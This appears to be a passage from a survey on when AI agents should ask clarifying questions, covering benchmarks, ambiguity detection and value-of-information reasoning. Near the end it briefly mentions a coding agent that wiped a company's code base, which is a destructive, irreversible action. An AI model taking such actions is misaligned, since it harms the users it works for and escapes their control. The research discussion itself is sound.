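| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", without a length or a reader | Whether the user wants a spreadsheet or slides |
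| Constraint | Rules, limits, periods or methods | "List top customers", by revenue or by number of orders | Which months to include |
| Input | Which file, system or version to use | "Use the latest dataset", without a location | The finance database or the sales team's spreadsheets |
| Context | Background knowledge, jargon or local custom | "Send the report to the team", without saying which team | What "quarter" means in this office |

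The kinds overlap because the user could fill the gap about the quarter by listing the months (a constraint) or by explaining the company's calendar (context). The list also leaves out some problems. *Learning to Ask* (2024), which classified 1,000 real requests, found instructions that contained errors and others that the agent's tools couldn't carry out.

To measure the effect of such gaps, Pu and colleagues took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks and removed one or two pieces of information from each task. A language model chose the pieces by estimating how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one. One original task told the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered version still named both files and the columns of the finished spreadsheet but no longer mentioned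 any calculation.

Agents then attempted each altered task several times, and the results decided how serious the gap was:

- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: at least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts end in different states.
- Benign: every attempt ends in the same successful state.

Pu and colleagues discarded tasks where removing information had produced a different but sensible request. For instance, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" can become "Find me all users". Excluding these tasks makes sense for a benchmark, because it would be unfair to mark an agent wrong for following the request as written. But real users also leave out conditions like this, and then the agent can't tell from the wording that anything is missing.

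The final benchmark has 285 altered tasks. The table shows pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, averaged over models from late 2025 such as Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. In the last column, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the complete task.

| Source of the tasks | Complete task | Information missing | Missing, but the agent can ask |
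|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Most of the loss comes from the outcome-critical tasks. On those from MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 14% when information was missing, and recovered to 70% when the model could ask. It still succeeded on 90% of the benign tasks without asking. Some of this drop follows from how the tasks were classified, since a task counts as outcome-critical only because agents failed it. But the classification doesn't explain the recovery, which suggests that missing information was the obstacle.

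In a test by Pu and colleagues, vague wording hurt performance more than missing information did. Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 29.6% when they deleted information from office tasks, and 19.2% when they replaced it with a phrase like "the file". They suggest that an obvious gap can prompt an agent to ask a question, whereas it tends to guess confidently at what a vague phrase means. "The quarterly sales report" is vague in this way because it reads as if it were complete.

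Which of these classes a gap belongs to depends on the agent, so a gap that is benign for an agent that has read last year's reports may be critical for one that hasn't. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) instead treats a gap as harmless if the user would accept any sensible way of filling it. A request to sort staff by "seniority" is ambiguous because it could mean age, rank or joining date, but some users won't mind which reasonable meaning the agent chooses. The choice of font in the sales report is probably harmless in this sense, but the agent can't establish that by trying the task repeatedly, because it depends on what the user cares about.

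### Asking the model whether the request is clear

The simplest way to look for a gap in a request is to ask the model whether anything important is missing. This takes only one extra step and requires no special access to the model. But Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, consider it unreliable even with strong models, citing a 2024 benchmark. One reason is that the model assesses the request with the same knowledge it would use to carry it out. If it interprets "quarter" as a calendar quarter without considering alternatives, it will probably also classify the request as clear.

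A single question about clarity can also mix up doubt about what the user wants with doubt about whether the agent can deliver it. If the July figures won't load, asking the user which quarter they meant won't help. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), Gregory Matsnev prompts the model to report its confidence in its next action separately from its uncertainty about the request. This led to better clarification than existing approaches across several benchmarks and models.

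*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) uses a stricter test to tell the two apart. It counts a request as ambiguous if the model fails on it as written but succeeds once given the clarification. This works well for building a benchmark, where the researchers already have the clarification and the right answer, but an agent working on a sales report has neither.

### Measuring disagreement between several guesses

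Another approach is to have the model answer the same request several times, with some randomness, and see whether the answers agree. The agent groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the spread, often as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose six of ten attempts cover May through July and four cover April through June. Then H is about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. If all ten cover the same months, H is 0. The agent treats the request as ambiguous when H exceeds a threshold. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) mentions two research teams that have proposed entropy-based measures for deciding when to ask for clarification.

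Lee and colleagues explain why disagreement among a model's answers can mislead. A model asked where the Colosseum is might answer Rome, Italy or Europe, all of which are correct. Invented answers can also add disagreement when the request is clear. Consistently giving the same wrong answer is worse for an agent. A model that doesn't consider fiscal quarters may choose April through June ten times out of ten, so the entropy of its answers is zero even though it has misunderstood the request.

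Their own system, ARCHIVE, looks for contradiction instead of variety. It treats a question as ambiguous if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. The system works in three steps:

1. A small classifier picks out visibly broken or unfinished questions.
2. For the rest, a language model writes candidate answers, and a second model judges whether each pair agree, contradict each other or neither.
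3. Another classifier decides from the pattern of contradictions. One invented answer tends to contradict all the others, while real ambiguity spreads contradictions more widely.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 4,703 questions. On a score that counts both misses and false alarms, it beat other methods by up to 10.4% at identifying ambiguous questions and 21.6% at identifying unambiguous ones. It was also 16 times as fast as the best competing method.

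This test would help with the meaning of "quarter", since the two readings give different totals for "quarterly sales". It would help less with other parts of the task, such as whether to report by region or by product. Those two reports don't contradict each other, but only the one by region is useful to a board deciding about the northern office.

Repeated sampling also takes a lot of time and computation when the answer is a long piece of work. Pu and colleagues could run each task several times because they were building a benchmark, but an agent often can't do this while a user waits. Matsnev points out that many developers reach a model only through an interface that hides its internals, need quick responses and have no labelled examples of agents' work. He thinks these constraints rule out repeated sampling, as well as methods that read the model's word probabilities or need extra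 training. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, by Oh, Park and colleagues, notes that most research on measuring models' uncertainty still deals with single questions and answers.

### Keeping a weighted list of possible intents

Instead of inferring ambiguity from scattered answers, an agent can write down what the user might mean. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has a model state each interpretation together with its answer. The agent can then give each interpretation a weight and revise the weights as it learns more, using Bayes' rule:

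new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the evidence if that interpretation is right

Suppose the agent starts by giving a weight of 0.5 to fiscal quarters and 0.5 to calendar quarters. It then finds that the last three board reports all used fiscal quarters. If it considers this finding four times as likely when the user means fiscal quarters, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can keep updating the weights as it finds more evidence, so the method suits gaps in understanding that appear late in the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes a related approach, in which agents infer the user's hidden goal as they work from the user's replies, the state of their tools and the results of their actions.

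The weights always add up to 1, however, even if the right interpretation isn't on the list. An agent may be 99% sure that the user means fiscal quarters and have no entry for returned goods. The weights may also be very inaccurate, since they usually come from the model's own estimates. A statistical method called conformal prediction can partly correct for overconfidence if developers have suitable past examples.

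### Tracking each parameter of a tool call

Suri and colleagues narrow the problem by looking at what the agent has to fill in before it can act. A tool such as a database query has named parameters, and each parameter has a range of allowed values. In their system, SAGE-Agent, a language model proposes possible tool calls and marks any value it can't determine as unknown. The system then gives every parameter a certainty:

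- 1 if the call specifies a value
- 1 divided by the number of remaining options if the value is unknown and the options are finite
- a tiny number, 0.0001 in the experiments, if the value is unknown and could be anything

Multiplying the certainties of the individual parameters gives the certainty of the whole call. Suppose a sales query needs a type of quarter (fiscal or calendar), a treatment of returns (subtract or ignore) and a grouping with four options. If the user has specified none of them, the certainty is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or about 0.06. When the user says "fiscal", it doubles to about 0.13. The agent acts once the certainty is high enough or no available question is worth asking.

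ClarifyBench tests agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing documents, with a simulated user. On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o got 59.7% of tool calls fully right and asked 1.39 questions per task. An ordinary agent that could ask questions got 42.9% right with 2.68 questions. A method that samples possible solutions got 45.6% right with 3.42 questions, and needed more than twice as many calls to the model. Results varied a lot from task to task, but SAGE-Agent also did best with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B.

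Suri and colleagues' formula separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model less fully than they say, because the model still decides which values to mark as unknown. If the model fills in "calendar" instead of marking that value as unknown, the formula assigns it a certainty of 1. The formula also treats parameters as independent and all remaining options as equally likely, so a choice among fifty options counts as very uncertain even when one is obvious. SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per task when the request already contained everything it needed.

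A larger limitation is that many parts of a goal don't correspond to any parameter. For example, a database query has no field for the fact that the board is deciding whether to close the northern office. The agent could fill in every value correctly and still produce a report that doesn't help with that decision.

### How often language models check their understanding

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often models check understanding in ordinary conversation. They took 300 conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, taught them English or asked them to give to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

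GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain an act that builds common ground, such as a clarifying question. In emotional support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their messages and GPT-3.5 never did. Shaikh and colleagues concluded that models presume common ground instead of building it, and traced part of the problem to training on human preferences.

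Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not make it much better at noticing when one was needed. Follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, well above the human rate of 28%, but its agreement with people about when to ask stayed poor. For clarifying questions, agreement was slightly worse than chance.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%. They present this as a threefold gap, but people who played the assistant in a comparison set also clarified only 2% of the time. How often users had to correct the assistant is more telling. They did so in 18% of their turns with language models and 3% with human assistants, though the tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison either. After users signalled a problem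 in one turn, the chance of another in the next rose from 12% to 30%, perhaps partly because difficult requests cause trouble repeatedly.

The same study tested whether a model could predict such trouble from the user's request alone. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and a model trained for the purpose reached only 0.61, so the wording of a request seems to reveal only some of its gaps. The researchers used the trained model to choose 1,740 real requests for a benchmark called RIFTS. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23% on it, below the 33% expected from random choice. They did almost perfectly when no question was needed, but when one was, they took the appropriate initiative only about 2% of the time. Because the labels come from a weak predictor of users' behaviour, the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

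More recent results are less uniform. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) examined repair in four-turn conversations and found that some models almost completely resisted correction, while others gave in even to misleading corrections. In Pu and colleagues' LHAW experiments, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked one on the code repairs. However, the researchers had told the agents that information might be missing, so the agents didn't have to suspect it on their own.

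### Testing detection separately from asking

Ambig-SWE separates noticing a gap from making good use of the answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues started with 500 well-described problems from real software projects and had GPT-4o reduce each one to a vague summary. They tested six models under three conditions:

- Full: the agent gets the original description and can't ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
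- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and must question a simulated user who has the full description.

Every model solved significantly more problems in Interaction than in Hidden, with a relative gain of as much as 74%, which is about the gain from solving 20 problems in a hundred to solving 35. Every model also did significantly worse in Interaction than in Full. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

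These gains show how much answers help once someone else has noticed that details are missing. The instructions in Interaction stated that the user was holding back details, and without those instructions, the models almost never asked questions. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a real user might not.

In the detection test, the agent received either the full or the vague version of each problem and could choose whether to ask questions. Three versions of the instructions encouraged questions to different degrees. An agent scored a point for asking about a vague problem or not asking about a full one, so an agent that never asked would score 50%.

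| Model | Problems solved in Interaction | Detection, neutral instructions | Detection, moderate encouragement | Detection, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 62% | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | about 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 40% | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | about 28% | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | 69% | 57% | 51% |
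| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 48% | 47% | 52% |

The solved rates here combine the figures for attempts with and without file locations. The rates for the two strongest models are less certain than the others because another passage in the paper gives them as 46% and 41.8%.

Only the two Sonnet models were good at detecting missing information, and their performance depended on how strongly the instructions encouraged them to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the vague problems under neutral instructions and 18% under strong encouragement. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 81% under neutral instructions, and under strong encouragement it asked questions about 36% of the problems that were already clear. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was among the best at solving the problems, so being good at a task evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice what is missing from it.

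All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores have since risen on HiL-Bench, another test of whether agents ask for missing information. Ambig-SWE probably makes missing information easier to notice than it is in practice. Its summaries are much shorter and vaguer than the original descriptions, whereas a request for "the quarterly sales report" looks normal. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it didn't measure whether an agent would notice a gap halfway through a task.

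When an agent notices one gap in its understanding and asks about it, the user may become less likely to catch another. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that users who answer an agent's questions may feel understood and put less effort into checking the result. For example, if the agent asks about the quarter but overlooks returned goods, the user may be less likely to notice the omission.

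## How an agent decides whether to ask or act

Suppose the agent notices that "the quarterly sales report" could cover either of two periods. It can pull the figures for the period it thinks more likely, or ask the user which they meant. Asking takes some of the user's time but could save them from a useless report. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to weigh that time against the risk of a useless report.

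### The rule and a worked example

Say the agent estimates a 70% chance that the user means calendar quarters. That reading is wrong at this company, but the agent lacks that information. A report on the right period is worth 100 points to the user. A report on the wrong one is worth 20, since two of its three months are still useful. Answering a question takes time and attention worth 5 points to the user.

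If the agent acts now, its best choice is the calendar quarter, which yields 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 points on average. It should ask first, because it can then produce the right report whatever the user replies, which yields 100 − 5 = 95 points.

To state this generally, let b be the agent's belief, meaning the weight b(θ) it gives to each thing θ the user might want. Let U(θ, a) be the value of action a if the user wants θ. The value of acting now is the expected value of the best available action:

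V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q can get various answers y, each with probability p(y), and each answer changes the belief to b_y. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do once it has the answer:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent should ask if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of asking. In the example, VoI(q) is 100 − 76 = 24 and the cost is 5, so the agent should ask. It would make the same choice at any cost below 24, so it needs only a rough estimate of how much the user minds questions.

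The theory comes from 1960s research on business decisions. In 1966 Ronald Howard considered a company bidding for a contract and worked out how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the rival bid. Because a clairvoyant is always right, that amount is the most that any real source could be worth. Users are less reliable, so asking them is worth less. If the user replies "whatever you think" one time in five and otherwise answers correctly, the question about the quarter is worth 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 points.

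Apart from the time and trouble it takes, asking a question can't make the expected result worse if the agent's probabilities are sound, because the agent can still do what it would have done without the answer. But asking improves the expected result only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does. If the database held only calendar-quarter totals, the agent would produce the same report whatever the answer, so it would have no reason to ask.

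### When the user can correct the result

The calculation changes if the user can send back a wrong report. Suppose a correction leads to the right report but lowers its value to the user by 10 points. A wrong first attempt is then worth 90 instead of 20, and acting yields 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97. Asking yields 95, so the agent should now act. A question subtracts 5 points every time, whereas a correction subtracts 10 points 30% of the time, or 3 on average.

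This assumes that the user always notices the mistake. If they notice it with probability d, and otherwise keep a report worth 20, acting yields 76 + 21d. That exceeds 95 only if the user catches more than about 90% of such mistakes, and a busy user could easily catch fewer when the two quarters overlap. An agent should therefore rely on later correction only when a mistake would be obvious.

### Thresholds for asking and acting

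In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to software that offers help unprompted. His program LookOut read emails as the user opened them in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It could then create an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. The values here are invented:

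| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, creating one is worth 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p) on average, and the average values of the other options are calculated the same way. With these values, doing nothing is best when p is below 0.25, and creating the appointment is best when p is above 0.83. In between, the program should ask. Once it has these two thresholds, the program only has to compare p with them to choose an option.

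The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it creates one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act on a lower probability. LookOut also let users set the values or the thresholds themselves. Horvitz doesn't report testing whether this served them better than a simpler rule.

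Another of his principles is that an uncertain program should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out which day a meeting was on, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Similarly, the sales agent could list the monthly figures from April through July, letting the user add up either quarter. If the user valued that list at 96 points, providing it would be slightly better than asking.

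### Choosing which question to ask

An agent that decides to ask still has to choose a question. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, rank possible questions by how useful their likely answers would be. In their example, someone on a forum wants help with settings on the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking the make of their wifi card is worth little because the answer wouldn't help. Asking whether they have one exact version on one type of processor is too specific, because the answer will probably be "no", which rules out very little.

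Their score for a question is the average usefulness of its answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

EVPI(q) = Σ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

Here, a is a possible answer and U measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. To find candidate questions and answers, the system looks up ten similar posts and collects the questions people asked about them and the information the original posters then supplied. Rao and Daumé built the system using 77,097 posts from three technical forums.

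Rao and Daumé tested the system on 500 posts, each judged by two experts. For 27.7% of posts, at least one expert considered the system's top question the best. The figure was 25.2% for a comparable neural network that didn't average over possible answers, and 17.5% for random choice. The system's small lead over other neural networks was no longer statistically significant when they excluded the question someone had actually asked about each post from the candidates. The experts seldom agreed on the best question, though one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other.

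The score doesn't subtract the value of acting now or the burden of asking. An agent can use it to choose among questions, but needs the fuller rule to decide whether any of them is worth asking.

### Why reducing uncertainty is the wrong target

Many systems choose the question that they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. They measure this by expected information gain, the average drop in entropy once the answer arrives:

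EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y) H(b_y)

Suppose the agent is also unsure which of two fonts the user would like and gives each a probability of 50%. A question about the font is expected to provide 1 bit of information, while the question about the quarter, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, is expected to provide only 0.88 bits. An agent that maximizes information gain would therefore ask about the font first. But if the report is worth 100 points in either font, the answer about the font adds no value, while the answer about the quarter is worth 24 points. Asking about the font would only lose the user 5 points.

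Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. It results from replacing the value of the finished task with the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the user's true intent, and assuming that questions carry no penalty and that the agent learns nothing from acting. Information gain therefore rewards the agent for knowing what the user wants rather than for delivering it. This makes sense in a guessing game like Twenty Questions, where finding the right answer is the whole task.

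Asking until entropy falls below a fixed threshold has the same flaw. Whether 0.88 bits of uncertainty is acceptable depends on whether the user would lose 80 points or 1 from a mistake.

### Assistance games

So far the user has only answered questions. In practice, users also volunteer information, correct mistakes and do part of the work. Assistance games cover all of this in one model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define one as a game between a human and a robot with:

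- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule for how the players' actions change the world
- a reward that depends on a parameter θ, which only the human knows
- a prior probability for each θ and starting state, known to both players
- a discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count

Both players receive the same reward, so the robot has no goal beyond the human's. It benefits from learning θ, and the human benefits from teaching it. Asking a question is one of the robot's possible actions, and the robot should ask when doing so leads to more reward than the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without the full history. This makes the problem much easier to solve, though often still very hard.

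One of their examples shows why the human should teach. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values each paperclip at 0.51 and each staple at 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, but the robot would then infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each and the robot takes this as a sign of near indifference, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A user who adds "May through July, because the board compares fiscal quarters" similarly takes a few extra seconds to help the agent choose well.

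For years, researchers could solve these games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised that number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰, using a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the design. The assistant reduced a simulated player's actions from 200 to 158, and together they completed more of the house. Real players also needed fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant once built walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

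The assistant learned what players wanted from what they built, rather than by asking. An agent making a sales report sees much less of what the user is doing, so it has to rely more on conversation. In theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, provides the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the two players interact repeatedly.

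### REVOIR: applying the rule to conversation

REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced in September 2026, brings assistance games to language models. A conversation has too many possible intents and replies for exact calculation, so REVOIR has a language model write a handful of each and estimate their values. When answering questions, it works as follows:

1. The model lists five things the user might mean and scores from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
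2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each possible intent. The weighted average of these ratings is the immediate value of acting.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each one, it writes the reply that a user with each intent would give, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that. The weighted average, less the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
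4. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the model also simulates the corrections. REVOIR adds the expected value of answering again to the value of acting.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if that has the higher value, and otherwise gives its answer. After any reply it starts again.

In step 4, REVOIR treats the chance of a correction as 1 minus the highest weight. If the agent gives calendar quarters a weight of 0.7, this chance is 0.3, as in the worked example.

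Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One example is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which is ambiguous because the film has several versions. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that maximizes information gain, and ReAct is an ordinary agent that reasons before each step.

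| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Score | Questions plus corrections, when possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| REIGN | 2.0 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |

REVOIR's answers here were similar in quality to ReAct's, but it needed only about half as many clarifications. It also sensibly asked fewer questions when it could be corrected, going from 1.9 to 1.0 per conversation, while every other method that could ask questions asked more. However, REVOIR requires more computation. Without corrections, it used about four times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) as ReAct.

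With GPT-5.4-mini, the ordinary ReAct agent asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw similar trends in other reasoning models. They think the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they need more information. They tested this only on small, cheap models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

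The test's scoring didn't penalize length, so a model could do well by covering every possibility. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite apparently did this when it reasoned more and answered immediately, and it beat all the methods that asked questions. For example, it answered a question about Santa by naming five actors, each from a different version. A user might be happy to get five actors' names but not to get five sales reports after asking for one.

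In the second test, ADAPT, an agent does simulated household tasks, like making an omelet, for a user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The table shows the share of preferences that Llama-3.1-70B satisfied. The ranges cover both new users and users whose preferences had served as examples or training data.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
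| Ordinary prompting | 34–35% | 2.3 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56–59% | 2 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions. But deciding when to ask explains only part of this improvement. Ordinary prompting produced about as many questions as REVOIR, so REVOIR's advantage over it must come from better questions or better use of the answers.

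REVOIR's performance depended heavily on how it recorded its beliefs. The results above come from a version that kept a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, versions that weighed complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33–36%, no better than ReAct. An agent preparing a sales report would probably also do better tracking the quarter, the returns and the grouping separately than comparing a few complete descriptions of the report.

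### Pricing the user's effort

REVOIR's question-answering tests penalized messages only once they exceeded a word limit, so the agent could ask short questions without penalty. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty for every question to represent the user's mental effort. The method is otherwise similar to REVOIR's. A language model estimates the probability of each intent, simulates replies to possible questions, and asks the best question if its value exceeds the penalty.

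Their tests show how the stakes affect the decision. In one, the agent had to identify an animal from 100 candidates, with 1 point for a correct guess. In another, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, with 10 points for a correct diagnosis. The penalty for each question was the same in both, but the agent kept asking for longer about diseases because a correct diagnosis was worth more. An agent that asks until it reaches a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, ignores this difference.

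Dong and colleagues compared their method with rules that ask a fixed number of questions or stop at a certain confidence, tuning those rules separately for each price. These are the average points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of the two tasks:

| Price per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
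| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The method performed best without any tuning when the penalty for asking a question was lower, but at the highest penalty it did worse than never asking. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it could always choose not to ask. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help, which does the most harm when the penalty is high.

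The penalties assigned to questions are assumptions. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first, and they acknowledge that modelling people's mental effort accurately is an open problem. Researchers have measured some of the actual harm interruptions cause, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines how the decision changes when several tasks need one person's attention.

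### Where the calculation can go wrong

The rule depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the agent gives calendar quarters a 95% chance when the evidence supports only 70%. Acting then appears to yield 96 points, slightly more than asking, so the agent doesn't ask and loses the user 19 points on average. If it hasn't thought of fiscal quarters at all, it will calculate that asking about the quarter has no value. Dong and colleagues found their models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases, where mistakes are more serious.

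REVOIR also has to predict how users will respond, usually with the same model that lists the intents and rates the answers, so anything that model misses can affect every step. But when no corrections were possible, REVOIR's answers scored highest among the methods tested even though the simulated user brushed off 20% of its questions with replies it had not allowed for, such as "Just go with your best guess".

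More importantly, real users may miss mistakes that simulated users catch. Nine people read REVOIR and ReAct conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but mostly when it accepted the answer. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, including some that looked fine but conflicted with the question's intended meaning. If real users do miss such mistakes, tests with simulated users make acting first and relying on corrections look safer than it is.

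REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both look only one question ahead, which can lead an agent to act when asking several questions would be better. Suppose a report is worth 100 if the agent gets both the quarter and the treatment of returns right, and 20 otherwise. Each is a 50/50 guess, and the user is in a meeting, so each question reduces that value by 25. Acting now yields 40 on average. Asking one question and then acting yields 60 − 25 = 35, so the agent acts. But asking both would yield 100 − 50 = 50. An agent can sometimes avoid this problem by putting both questions in one message.

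Rare harm that the user can't undo is harder to handle. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete some old files, and there is a small chance that they include the only copy of the company's sales records. Deleting the right files adds 100 points, losing the records subtracts 10,000, and asking a question still subtracts 5. The agent should ask if the chance of losing the records is above roughly 1 in 2,000. But a language model's stated confidence is unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, and a list of five likely intents may omit the dangerous one.

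Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention that a coding agent from Replit wiped a company's code base in 2025, but neither their tests nor those of Dong and colleagues include actions like that. Developers can avoid relying on such estimates for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders by requiring the agent to get the user's confirmation every time.

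## When to ask, and what asking too much or too little costs

The user's answer about the quarter is most useful before the agent starts work, but that is also when the agent knows least about what it needs to ask. Last quarter's board report may be on the company's shared drive, and reading it would settle the question, so an agent that asks immediately may interrupt the user for something it could have found in a minute. But if it waits too long, it may have built every chart on the wrong months by the time it asks, or sent the board a wrong total, which the user's answer can't undo.

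An agent over-asks when it asks a question that isn't worth the burden, and under-asks when it acts on a guess though a question would have been worth asking. To apply the rule for choosing between asking and acting, the agent needs numbers for the burden of a question and the harm of a mistake, and both change as the work goes on.

### Why an answer loses value over time

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a bound on what an answer is worth once work has begun:

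VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of information if the answer arrives at time t, and VOI(0) is its value before the work starts. C(t), or commitment, is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. An answer can therefore improve only the part of the work that the agent hasn't already based on a guess. Suppose learning the quarter is worth 24 points at the start. If the agent has taken ten actions and four of them depended on the months, C is 0.4, and the answer is now worth at most 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 points.

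Agents probably commit to guesses about some kinds of missing information faster than others. The output the user wants affects nearly every step, so an agent quickly commits to a guess about it. The location of the data affects only the steps that use the data. Learning about a constraint late might even do harm, because the agent has to change finished work to fit it. In one task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report's figures should be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they rescaled the figures they had.

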